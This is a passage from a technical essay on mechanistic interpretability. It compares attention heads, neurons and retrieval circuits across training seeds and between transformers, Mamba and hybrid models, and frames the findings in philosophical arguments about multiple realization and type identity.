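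## Neurons and attention heads in networks trained from different seeds

Language models have too many possible inputs for researchers to test them all, as they can with a network that adds modulo 59. Researchers therefore mostly compare language models across seeds by checking whether single neurons and attention heads in one network have counterparts in another, and the results depend on how they define a counterpart.

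*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways components of two networks can correspond. The list is inspired by how neurophysiologists sort cells into types.

- Function: the components meet the same functional definition, wherever they are.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Development: they emerge at about the same point in training.
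- Relations: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configuration: they occupy the same region of weight space, or form the same geometric pattern in the weights or activations.

Trott thinks two circuits probably need to correspond only in function to count as doing the same thing. The other four kinds of correspondence still matter for type identity, which requires a description of the component that doesn't mention its role. If the component filling a role always appeared at the same depth and received input from the same sort of earlier head, that role would be a good candidate for type identity.

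According to Trott, induction heads correspond in four of these ways. Heads that meet the functional definition appear in models of various sizes, develop along similar trajectories, tend to be at similar relative depths, and work with a previous-token head. Trott treats the last point as true by definition. But a head that does arithmetic on positions could pass Olsson and colleagues' two tests without a previous-token head, so researchers have to check in each network whether the induction head works with one.

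### When and where previous-token heads appear

Trott tested development and position on a very simple kind of head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The networks came from the Pythia family, whose developers have released nine training runs with different seeds at each of several sizes. Trott used four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and 16 checkpoints from each run. The networks read sentences from ten English stories, and each head h received the score

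R_h = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n,

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A_h(i, i − 1) is the attention the head pays from token i to the token before it. A head that always puts all its attention on the previous token scores 1.

In all four sizes, the highest score in the network rose sharply at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after the network had trained on about two billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on training step explained 95% of the variance across all 36 networks. Trajectories correlated at 0.99 on average between networks of the same size and at 0.95 between networks of different sizes. In larger networks, the score rose more steeply, slightly earlier and to a higher peak.

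These figures are less precise than they look. Pythia's early checkpoints are at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, followed by step 1,000, so two runs that seem to develop at the same time could do so at steps that differ by a factor of nearly two. Any two curves that stay flat and then rise at the same checkpoint will also correlate strongly. Even so, the random starting weights don't seem to delay previous-token attention for long.

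The heads' positions were less regular. In the smallest model, the heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, Trott found some sign that attention to the previous token peaked in the middle layers and was lower in later ones. When Trott instead scored heads by comparing their attention to the previous token with their attention to the current one, the positional results changed but the developmental results did not.

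Trott did not test what these heads contribute to the networks' predictions, so the study shows that an attention pattern recurs, but not that a role does. Rivière and Trott (2025) provide some causal evidence in *Start Making Sense(s)*, a study of how Pythia models separate the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well the distance between a model's two encodings of "lamb" predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. In the 14-million-parameter model, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from the ambiguous word to the word before it. When these heads' query and key matrices were set to zero, the share of its original performance that the model kept was about 21 percentage points lower than when the same was done to two other heads in that layer.

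In the 410-million-parameter model, Rivière and Trott ablated six heads that attended to the disambiguating word even more reliably. The extra loss was under one percentage point on average across layers and zero in the last layer. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, and their functions may overlap. Heads with similar attention patterns can therefore have a large effect in one network and almost none in another.

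The relative importance of heads can also change during a single training run. In the smaller model, ablating head 1 of layer 3 did damage earlier in training, while ablating head 2 did damage later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton" and present it as a preliminary finding. If the finding holds up, a role can persist through training while the head that realizes it changes, and two seeds compared at one checkpoint may be at different stages of the same change.

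Trott also cites Tigges and colleagues (2024), who followed several circuits through training in Pythia models and found that they developed along fairly similar trajectories in models of different sizes. Circuits could develop at similar times even if different kinds of heads filled the roles in each model, or if roles passed from one head to another more often in some models than in others.

### Neurons that are active on the same inputs

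The best-known study of individual neurons across seeds is from 2024. Gurnee and colleagues took five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in seed, ran 100 million tokens through them, and looked for pairs of neurons that were active on the same tokens. With so many neurons to choose from, the best match for any neuron will look fairly good by chance, so they subtracted a baseline. The *excess correlation* of neuron i in the first model is

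ϱ_i = average over the other models m of (max_j ρ_ij − max_j ρ̄_ij).

Here ρ_ij is the correlation between the activations of neuron i and neuron j of model m, and ρ̄_ij is the correlation after a random matrix has mixed the activations within each layer of model m. The difference measures how much better neuron i matches a real neuron than a random mixture of neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, and acknowledged that the threshold was arbitrary. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. A neuron with a close match in one of the other seeds usually had one in all of them, and the closest match tended to be at a similar depth.

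The neurons that recurred across seeds, called universal neurons, mostly responded to simple properties of the text. Many responded to a single word or part of a word, and others to position in the text, a comma as the previous token, or medical writing. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that responded most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. Universal neurons were inactive most of the time and had larger weights than other neurons in their layer.

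This was evidence against strong universality at the level of single neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the individual neuron is the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. The result doesn't show that more than 95% of roles differ between seeds. One network might spread the information that a token is a name over thirty neurons, and another might spread it over thirty neurons in different proportions. The two groups could carry the same information and have the same effects without any neuron in one correlating strongly with a neuron in the other. A high correlation doesn't prove a shared role either, because two neurons can be active on the same tokens but write different things to the residual stream.

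It is also unclear how the share of universal neurons changes with model size. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that larger models may have proportionally fewer, but they found almost the same share in GPT-2 medium as in the much smaller Pythia-160M, and they tested no model larger than GPT-2 medium.

### How closely attention patterns match

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did the most extensive comparison of attention heads in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 1,210 GPT-like networks in 26 configurations. For 24 of these configurations, they trained 50 networks each from different seeds, varying the number of layers (two, four or eight), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), the training algorithm (one of two) and whether the networks had MLPs. The other two configurations were twelve-layer versions of GPT-2 small, for which they trained only five networks each.

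Their stability score measures how well a head in one network, the anchor, matches some head in the same layer of each other network. On a given text, a head's attention forms a table with a row for every token, showing how the head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones. Bali and colleagues compute the score in five steps:

1. Write the table for anchor head i on prompt p as one long list of numbers, do the same for head j in the other network, and take the cosine: s_ij(p) = cos(vec A_i(p), vec A_j(p)).
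2. Average over a set P of 100 prompts: s̄_ij = (1/|P|) Σ_p s_ij(p).
3. Keep the best match in the other network's layer: s_i = max_j s̄_ij.
4. Average this over the other N − 1 networks to get the head's stability: S_i = (1/(N − 1)) Σ s_i.
5. Average over the H heads in a layer to get the layer's stability: S_layer = (1/H) Σ_i S_i.

The third step makes the score independent of the order of the heads. Rotating the residual stream does not change the score either, because it leaves attention weights unchanged. These are the two symmetries that most often make matching networks look different.

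These cosines need careful interpretation, though, because they can depend on the length of the text. For example, one head might always attend to the previous token and another always to the first token. The first token can only attend to itself, so on a text of three tokens the first head's table has the rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and every row of the second head's table is (1, 0, 0). Their cosine is 2/3, although the heads follow different rules. For a text of n tokens it is 2/n, so the same pair scores 0.4 on five tokens and 0.04 on fifty.

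The middle layers were the least stable. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, and in models with eight or twelve layers the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through. When Bali and colleagues let heads match across layers, the scores rose only slightly, so movement between layers explains little of the drop in stability, though the best matches for middle-layer heads were more often in a neighbouring layer.

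Part of the dip may arise because heads vary more within some layers than others. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble one another, while those in the middle layers are more distinctive. If all eight heads in a layer attend in nearly the same way, any of them will match any head in the same layer of another network. Unlike Gurnee and colleagues' excess correlation, the score does not correct for this. The same problem affects the finding that stability fell as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. Longer prompts may reveal real differences, but by the arithmetic above, poorly matched heads would score lower on longer texts anyway.

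Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is much more stable than the heads that write to it. This would make sense if different sets of heads produced similar combined outputs. However, they compared residual streams by centred kernel alignment and heads by the cosine similarity of their attention tables, and a score of 0.9 on one measure isn't equivalent to 0.9 on the other. The size of the difference therefore has no clear meaning, though its direction is plausible.

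The training algorithm had a large effect. Half of the configurations used Adam and half used AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. AdamW clearly made heads more stable in the eight- and twelve-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, but it made little difference in two- and four-layer models with MLPs. The models' ability to predict text hardly changed. The amount of variation between seeds therefore depends on more than the task, the data and the architecture. A researcher who found unstable heads in networks trained with Adam might find more stable ones by switching to AdamW.

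Bali and colleagues suspect that large weights cause the instability, since layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in 25 of the 26 configurations. But eight of the 26 have only two layers, and a correlation between two points can only be 1 or −1. In the other 18 it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. The experiment with AdamW is better evidence, because it changed the training instead of just comparing layers, though AdamW may also affect stability in other ways.

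In the later layers, removing the less stable heads tended to damage the model's predictions more. The correlations were small and noisy, as Bali and colleagues acknowledge. If the trend is real, it counts against strong universality, because the heads that matter most in those layers would be the hardest to find again in a network trained from a different seed.

### What attention patterns leave out

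An attention table records which tokens a head attends to, but not what it writes to the residual stream. A stability score based on attention could therefore count a name mover in one network as a successful match for a head in another that lowers the logit of the name it attends to, as head 10.7 does in GPT-2 small.

Whether two heads look alike also depends on the text used to compare them. The two layer-3 heads that Rivière and Trott studied both attended from "lamb" to the clue, "marinated", in the original sentences. When the researchers inserted a filler phrase, as in "marinated sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to the clue, but head 2 attended mainly to the word just before "lamb". The heads had looked alike only because the clue came just before "lamb" in the original sentences. Two heads from different seeds could similarly agree on 100 general prompts but differ on sentences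 that nobody tried.

Conversely, a role may be present in the other network despite a low score, because several heads may share it there. To find out whether the role recurs, researchers have to intervene on groups of components and observe how the output changes.

### How many components carry the answer

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, made such interventions on every possible group of components in small networks, and on a large number of groups in language models. They used interchange interventions. For a set S of components, the success rate μ_S is the proportion of cases in which replacing the activations of S with those from a second input makes the network give the second input's answer. The *circuit size* is the number of components in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold τ:

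M_τ = min{|S| : μ_S > τ}.

He and colleagues first trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward. Each had six hidden units and learned to report with 100% accuracy whether the number of 1s so far was odd. Suppose a network has read 110, which has an even number of 1s, and is about to read 010. Its final answer should be "odd". But if the researchers first replace some hidden units with their values after 100, which has an odd number of 1s, and those units carry the running answer, the final answer should change to "even". There are only 512 such combinations, so the researchers could calculate every success rate exactly. At a threshold of 0.9, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

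The same method works for indirect object identification. It pairs a sentence in which John gives the drink with one in which Mary does, and replaces the outputs of some attention heads at the last token of the first sentence with those from the second. The intervention succeeds if the model now prefers "John" as the recipient. Using 2,048 pairs of prompts, He and colleagues tried this in six models: OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in seed. In each model they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads, and every single head and every pair among all 144. The models' accuracy on the task was between 98.9% and 99.8%.

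| Model | Success rate of best pair | Success rate of best three | Heads needed at 0.9 | Heads needed at 0.95 | Smallest sufficient set at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
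| Seed 777 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |

The other five models come from a separate project with its own training recipe and an extra rescaling of the attention scores, so the seed alone does not explain how they differ from OpenAI's model. Those five differ from one another only in seed. Each needs exactly two heads at a threshold of 0.9, and in each only one of the 10,296 possible pairs is enough.

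In every seed, the sufficient pair has one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. The head numbers within each layer vary, but those are arbitrary. Head 8.7 appears twice, which is weak evidence of a pattern because five random draws from twelve heads include a repeat about 62% of the time. The heads that carry this answer seem much more consistent across seeds than neurons do. Gurnee and colleagues took their GPT-2 models from the same project, and in GPT-2 small only about 4% of neurons had a close match across seeds.

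A difference in circuit size would not be enough to show multiple realization. Two networks might follow the same steps, but one might split a step between two heads while the other uses only one. By Polger and Shapiro's fourth condition, that could be ordinary variation within a kind. Equal circuit size does not guarantee the same mechanism either, since two heads could carry the answer in more than one way. Similarly, we cannot tell from the recurrent networks' counts of two, three and four units whether those units encode the running answer differently.

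### Thresholds and changes during training

Circuit size can change abruptly when the network has hardly changed. If the best pair of heads has a success rate of 0.951, the circuit size at a threshold of 0.95 is two, but if a little more training lowers that rate to 0.949, it becomes three or more. Accuracy need not change, because it depends on the whole network, not just that pair.

He and colleagues observed changes in circuit size during training. In one recurrent network, the circuit size at a threshold of 0.9 fell from four to three between two checkpoints, while accuracy stayed at 100%. In one of the GPT-2 seeds, the circuit size at 0.95 rose from two to three and then returned to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. A researcher who compared that model's checkpoints as if they were separate seeds would find two circuit sizes in a single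 training run.

The choice of threshold also affects whether seeds appear to agree. At 0.9, all five seeds need two heads, but at 0.95, seeds 49 and 343 need a third. A reader might take the first result alone as support for strong universality, or the second alone as evidence of variation. The success rates are more informative, because they show that the best pair of heads succeeds at a rate between 0.905 and 0.975 in every seed.

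### What a finite number of interventions can certify

The paper by He and colleagues is mainly about how many interventions a researcher needs to establish a claim about a mechanism. Success rates normally come from a sample of prompts, so a set of heads may appear to clear the threshold by luck. They define a *certificate* as a procedure for deciding whether to assert a claim, with at most a fixed probability α of asserting it if it is false, however long the experiment runs.

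Their central quantity is D*, the average information per trial that distinguishes the actual network from the nearest network in which the claim would be false. If D* is zero, no amount of data can certify the claim. If it is positive, a procedure that is sure to certify the claim needs on average at least

ln(1/α) / D*

trials. For the claim that some set of at most k heads exceeds the threshold, what matters is the best such set. If its success rate is μ, then

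D* = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ)).

With τ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3. In seed 81 the best pair succeeds at a rate of 0.975, which gives D* ≈ 0.043 and a minimum of about 70 interventions. In OpenAI's model the best three heads succeed at a rate of 0.905, so D* is only about 0.00014 and the minimum is roughly 21,000. He and colleagues' procedure took a median of 391 interventions for seed 81 and 93,916 for OpenAI's model. Close to the threshold, halving the gap between the success rate and τ roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed to support a claim.

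The usual practice takes less computation but is less reliable. Researchers test each candidate set on a batch of prompts and report any set that clears the threshold. He and colleagues placed the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate, so no set should have been reported. The practice still reported one 38% of the time with 100 prompts per set, and 16% of the time with 2,000. Such errors could make two seeds appear to differ in circuit size when they don't.

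Finding one set of three heads that performs a task shows that three are enough, but showing that two are not enough requires ruling out every pair. He et al. did both in some of the seven instruction-tuned models they audited, which had 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. For recalling the capitals of countries, they certified a circuit size of exactly two heads in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and exactly three in the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion. All three were at least 99.9% accurate. These models differ in size as well as seed, so the result describes variation across a model family.

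Outputs alone sometimes cannot show which mechanism a network uses. He and colleagues constructed a recurrent network and a chain without feedback that have the same input–output behaviour at a certain delay, so D* is zero for any experiment that only sets the input and reads the output at that delay. Recording a single internal unit, even through a noisy sensor, gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. An experimenter who records only some internal units may face the same difficulty as one who sees only outputs.

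For the GPT-2 models, a certificate covers only attention heads at the last token of sentences built from twelve templates. It can show that two heads carry enough information to switch the answer, but not what each head does with that information.

### Relations and weights

There is less evidence about relations between components and about weights than about activity. Trott mentions Zhang and colleagues (2024), who report analogous circuit structures in models trained on different languages. But the study of previous-token heads did not examine what other heads do with their output. The pairs of heads in the five GPT-2 seeds suggest a recurring relation, because the layer 8 head comes early enough to influence the one in layer 9 or 10, but He and colleagues did not isolate that connection. Path patching from the earlier head to the later head's queries could test it in each seed. If the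 later head's attention changed in the same way in every seed, the pairs would resemble the S-inhibition heads and name movers in OpenAI's model, which would give some support to a type identity defined by wiring.

Networks trained from different seeds can differ by a rotation of the residual stream, which makes their weights hard to compare directly. But a rotation doesn't change the angle between two weight vectors in the same network. Gurnee and colleagues measured the angle between each neuron's output weights and the direction that raises a given token's logit. In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the logits of a coherent group of tokens, such as years, became more common after about the middle of the network. Near the end, neurons that lower the logits of such a group became much more common.

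Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on a neuron with large output weights in the last layer of one GPT-2 medium network. The neuron barely changed the ranking of the possible next tokens, but fixing its activation at higher values made the model less confident. This happened because the neuron enlarged the residual stream, and the final normalisation then shrank the differences between the logits. A GPT-2 small network had a neuron with a similar effect and another with the opposite effect.

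The pattern across layers describes populations of neurons. Two networks could have the same proportion of neurons that promote a coherent group of tokens at every depth, even if the groups differ or the same groups are divided differently among the neurons. This may be why the five seeds are so similar in these statistics even though only about one neuron in eighty has a close match.

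## The same role in transformers and in networks without attention

Most of the comparisons so far have been between networks with the same kinds of parts, so a role that one attention head had could turn up in another. A network without attention has no heads. If it can still retrieve what followed an earlier token, that role cannot be identical to any kind of attention head.

A fair test needs a description of the role that doesn't mention attention. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head partly by which token it attends to, so no component of a network without attention can meet their definition. A neutral description is that, given A B … A, the component raises the logit of B because B followed A earlier in the text.

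### A running state and a short convolution

*State-space models* are language models that process text with a running memory instead of attention. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. While a transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, a Mamba layer keeps a *state* of fixed size and updates it at each token. Before the update, a *short convolution* mixes the layer's input at the current token with its inputs at up to three preceding tokens. The convolution's weights depend on how far back a token is, not on which token it is. The layer then adds its output to the residual stream, as an attention layer does.

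Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, give the equations for Mamba-2, a later version. With k for key, v for value and q for query, the state m and its reading y at token t are

m_t = a_t m_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

y_t = m_tᵀ q_t = Σ_{s≤t} (a_{s+1} ⋯ a_t)(q_t·k_s) v_s.

Each token adds a value to the state under a key, and the factors a make older entries fade. The current token retrieves values according to how well their keys match its query. The original Mamba works similarly, except that different parts of the state fade at different rates.

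Attention also weights values by the match between query and key, but it passes the matches through a softmax, which can exaggerate the differences between them. Suppose two values have the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the query is (1, 0). The matches are 1 and 0.6. Ignoring fading, the state returns a mixture in which the wrong value has 37.5% of the weight. An attention head that scales the matches up to 10 and 6 gives the wrong value less than 2%. The state avoids such mixtures completely only if its keys are perpendicular, and the number of perpendicular keys can't exceed the number of dimensions each key has.

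### One retrieval, step by step

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used path patching to trace how a 24-layer Mamba model with 130 million parameters completes the pattern A B … A. They used random sequences with the two As 8 to 128 tokens apart.

They first replaced each layer's state just before the second A with the state from a text that had another token in place of B. At layer 17, this lowered the logit of B by 8.1 to 10.2 on average, depending on the distance. The next largest effects, at layers 12 and 20, were about 2 at most. They then found that B enters layer 17's state one token late. Replacing the state's input at the token after B lowered the logit by 9.1 to 16.8, while replacing it at B itself had almost no effect.

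At the token after B, the convolution's window includes both A and B. Replacing the convolution's input at B's position with a different token's input lowered the logit by 9.1 to 15.2. Doing the same at A's position lowered it by 8.3 to 11.4, even though B was unchanged.

| Step | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Join A to B | A previous-token head writes A into B's stream | Layer 17's convolution combines A and B at the token after B |
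| Keep the record | The key and value at B remain available | Layer 17's state carries the record forward |
| Find the record | A head in a later layer matches the second A to the key at B | Layer 17 reads its state at the second A |
| Give the answer | The later head's output raises B's logit | Layer 17's output raises B's logit |

The most informative result is that changing A disrupts layer 17. This change would not disrupt a component that finds B by arithmetic on positions. In this respect, layer 17 resembles an induction head that matches shifted keys. However, Wang, Ge and colleagues did not intervene on the query at the second A, so the third step in Mamba is inferred from the other results.

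The role is the same in the transformer and the Mamba model, and at this level of detail the steps match too. The parts and their wiring differ, since one Mamba layer does what takes two attention layers in a transformer. The one-token delay is probably unimportant because it doesn't change how the layer finds the answer, though Wang, Ge and colleagues don't know why it arises.

### Associative recall

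Transformers and state-space models can appear to use different algorithms when researchers intervene only on whole layers. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on *associative recall*, in which the input is a list of key–value pairs followed by one of the keys. For example, the answer to A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C is 3. Each list had 32 pairs, and most of the networks had two layers.

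The researchers changed the relevant key in the list, which removed the information needed for the answer. They then restored the second layer's original input at a single token. If restoring it at the value (the 3) brings the answer back, the first layer has already joined the key to the value, and the second layer retrieves the value. If restoring it at the final C brings the answer back, the first layer has already done both steps. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for the widest networks. The Based architecture combines convolutions with a simplified form of attention, and DeltaNet is another recurrent model.

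| Architecture | Original | Key changed | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Arora and colleagues intervened inside Mamba's layers and found that the convolution joins key and value. In nine of the ten Mamba networks that had learned the task to some extent, the first layer's convolution moved the key's information to the token after the value, which is the next key in the list. Wang, Ge and colleagues found the same one-token delay in a model trained on ordinary text. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction too. Mamba seems to skip the joining step because both steps take place inside one layer, and interventions between layers cannot separate them.

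A one-layer Mamba reached 96% accuracy while one-layer attention networks failed, which confirms the difference in wiring. Mamba also needed its convolution to learn the task, and failed when the convolution was removed or covered only the current token.

The result changed in Arora and colleagues' second task, associative treecall, in which a grammar generates the text and a key and its value can be several places apart. Mamba learned this task even without its convolution, though less well. Without it, restoring the second layer's input at the value did the most to recover the answer, so the first layer's state now joined the pairs and the second layer retrieved them. Two versions of Mamba that differ only in the convolution therefore divide the same steps differently among their parts.

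### Retrieval in larger models

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) reports a common mechanism in the transformer Llama-3.1-8B and the state-space models Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. On multiple-choice questions, a *gather head* condenses each answer option into the option's last token, and an *aggregate head* in a later layer combines these summaries to pick the correct letter. In a shortened version of Llama, removing one head of either kind reduced accuracy from 66% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing.

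These models are not three independent cases, because Llamba's developers distilled it from Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it to imitate that model, so it may have inherited the mechanism. Falcon-Mamba is better evidence for convergence. The mechanism works less well in the state-space models, which spread their weight more evenly over tokens and need more heads to perform the same role.

Bick and colleagues present their finding as contradicting Arora and colleagues, and attribute the conflict to the use of small networks and artificial tasks. The disputed claim is that state-space models retrieve directly, without first joining keys and values. Arora and colleagues qualified this claim for Mamba after looking inside its layers, so the conflict is smaller than it seems.

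### Shared features

Wang, Ge and colleagues also compared the information the two architectures carry. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Mamba-130M and of Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same data, and recorded when each feature was active over a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they found the most closely correlated feature anywhere in Mamba. The average correlation was 0.74. It was 0.76 when they compared Pythia with a copy trained from another seed, and 0.81 when they kept the same network and retrained only the autoencoders.

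On these figures, changing the architecture adds little to the variation that a new seed already produces. But the comparison favours Mamba, which has twice as many layers. Each Pythia feature had 589,824 possible partners in Mamba and only 294,912 in the other transformer, and the best match from a larger pool tends to be closer. The closest matches were also mostly features that respond to a single token, which a network can read almost directly from its input. Features with more complex meanings matched less well in both Mamba and the other transformer.

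As with neurons, these correlations are evidence of representational agreement only, and the two networks may use a shared feature differently.

### Indirect objects without name-mover heads

The evidence on indirect object identification is less complete. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. Their sentences introduce three people and then repeat two of the names. In one example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, Lauren and Isaac give away a necklace, and the model must name Lucas as the recipient. The model is right about 96% of the time.

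Layer 39 performs much of the computation for the task. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso searched for small sets of layers that could do the task while no other layer moved relevant information between tokens. Every set contained layers 39 and 15. The convolution in layer 39 shifts each name forward by one token before the name enters the state. The researchers edited the state's input at the token after a name, subtracting the average activation for that name and adding the average for another. This made the model favour the substituted name more than 95% of the time. Layer 39 writes the relevant result only at the last token of the sentence, as the name movers do in GPT-2 small.

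It is unclear whether the steps before this match those in GPT-2 small, where earlier heads mark the repeated name mainly by its position. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, cites a formula that predicts GPT-2 small's logit difference with a weight of 2.31 on the position signal and 0.99 on the name itself. In Mamba, an average taken from the first mention of a name worked equally well in any of the first three name positions. Mamba may therefore exclude repeated names without using their positions, which would be a different algorithm. But Ensign and Garriga-Alonso point out that the network might store positions and correct for wrong ones. An earlier layer could also have used the positions before layer 39 received the names.

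So the two models have the same overall role and a similar last step, but the evidence doesn't settle whether they use the same algorithm. Researchers could help settle this with an interchange intervention, in which they give both models the same sentences, change only the position signal for the repeated name, and see whether each model's answer changes.

### Hybrid models

Hybrid models contain a few attention layers among many recurrent ones, so either kind of layer could fill the same role. Kale and colleagues tested twelve dense and hybrid models on two-step questions. For example, in one story the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, and the model is asked where the ball is. It has to work out "Alice" and use that to look up "garden".

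In the hybrid Nemotron-H, attention layers did most of the lookup. They make up only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens, but they accounted for 95% of the conversion from key to answer in one version of the task. The recurrent layers mainly carried the key to the attention layers.

But in some hybrids, attention and recurrent layers can both contribute to the same look-up. Kale and colleagues replaced the states of all the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with states from another story. They compared the effects of two replacement stories, one with Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, and one with the places swapped. In Nemotron-H, the swap multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 2.7. In another test, on two models, the answer followed Alice's name more than the position of the fact in the list. However, the swap rarely changed the model's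 first choice when the last attention layer was working normally.

Four of the seven hybrids showed this effect. Two of the others, Nemotron-H-47B and Nano-12B-v2, have the same kind of recurrent layer after their last attention layer but showed no sign of using it this way. Nano-9B-v2, which NVIDIA made by pruning and distilling Nano-12B-v2, does use it this way. A model can therefore have the right kind of component without using it for this role.

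Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, tested whether parts of different architectures are interchangeable. They studied models that look up a word in a list of eight pairs. A block of recurrent layers prepares the query, and the next attention layer uses it to find the right entry. They replaced this block in Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2, with the corresponding block from Qwen3.5, which uses a different update rule called Gated DeltaNet. They fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' activations but did not retrain either model.

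In the smaller pair of models, Granite's accuracy was 0.01 without the block and 0.92 with Qwen's block in its place. It was only 0.28 when the researchers inserted Qwen's block with its recurrent part switched off, so the linear maps alone do not explain the recovery. The reverse swap gave Qwen an accuracy of 0.95. In the larger pair, Qwen's block restored Granite's accuracy to 0.94, but the reverse swap raised Qwen's only from 0.35 to 0.46, compared with 0.75 for the intact model. Granite's larger model divides the job between two blocks with an attention layer between them, which may be why they don't work well together in Qwen.

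Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet blocks are therefore good candidates for a single kind when the role is preparing a query. But both are recurrent, so the swaps don't show that attention layers belong to the same kind as recurrent ones.

A third study, *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), describes a hybrid made from Llama-3.2-1B by keeping the 20 attention heads most important for retrieval and replacing the other 492 with state-space heads. In the hybrid, 11 of the 20 attention heads were critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of the 492 state-space heads. This is weaker evidence than the other two studies provide about where retrieval ends up when both kinds of head are available, because the 20 attention heads were kept for the retrieval they already did in Llama.

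### Is it attention under another name?

A defender of type identity can reply that Mamba does have attention. In the equation for y_t, the state returns values according to how well their keys match a query, which is roughly what an attention head does. Bick and colleagues use the term *temporal mixing heads* for both attention heads and their counterparts in state-space models, because one can write what either does as a table of weights between token positions.

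Similar equations are not enough to support the reply, because a network could have a state of this form without using it to look anything up. The reply first needs a definition of the kind that does not mention the role, for instance a component that stores values under keys and returns those whose keys match a query. It then needs interventions showing that the components work this way. Changing a stored key should stop the component from finding its value, exchanging two stored values should exchange the answers, and changing the query should redirect the look-up. The experiments on Mamba-130M and Nemotron-H fit the first two predictions, though in Nemotron-H the exchange usually shifted the odds without changing the answer.

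The convolution doesn't fit this definition, because its weights are fixed by distance and it doesn't compare keys with queries. It can still replace a previous-token head when the task is to join neighbouring tokens. According to Arora and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues found that a one-layer attention model can learn induction if it has a convolution that covers two tokens. The convolution and the head make the same contribution there, but only the head can join tokens that are further apart than the convolution's window. RecurrentGemma-9B's recurrent layers don't fit the definition either. They update each element of their state separately, so they have no store of key–value pairs for a query to search.

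Even where the definition fits, the way a network stores records matters. A transformer keeps a separate record for each token, so deleting the key and value at B leaves the other records intact. In Mamba, all records share one state, so resetting the state at any point between B and the second A should remove all of them. The shared state also leads to errors when keys are similar or numerous. This may be why Mamba gave the correct answer in associative recall an average probability of 74% at a width of 32 and 90% at 256, while attention reached 100% at both.

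This difference is relevant by Polger and Shapiro's criteria because keeping a record is part of how each network retrieves the answer. An induction head and Mamba's layer 17 are therefore a strong candidate for multiple realization, even though they follow the same steps. Type identity could still hold for a kind defined by those steps, but not for one defined by attention heads or by a separate record for each token.

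## The argument from variation against identity, and the replies

An induction head in a transformer and layer 17 of Mamba-130M both raise the logit of B after A B … A, but they have different parts. Since the 1960s, philosophers of mind have used cases like this to argue that mental states are not identical to brain states. For networks, the argument goes as follows:

1. Component a in one network and component b in another have the same task role, R.
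2. Component a is of kind K, but component b is not.
3. If R were identical to K, every component with R would be a K.
4. Therefore R is not identical to K.

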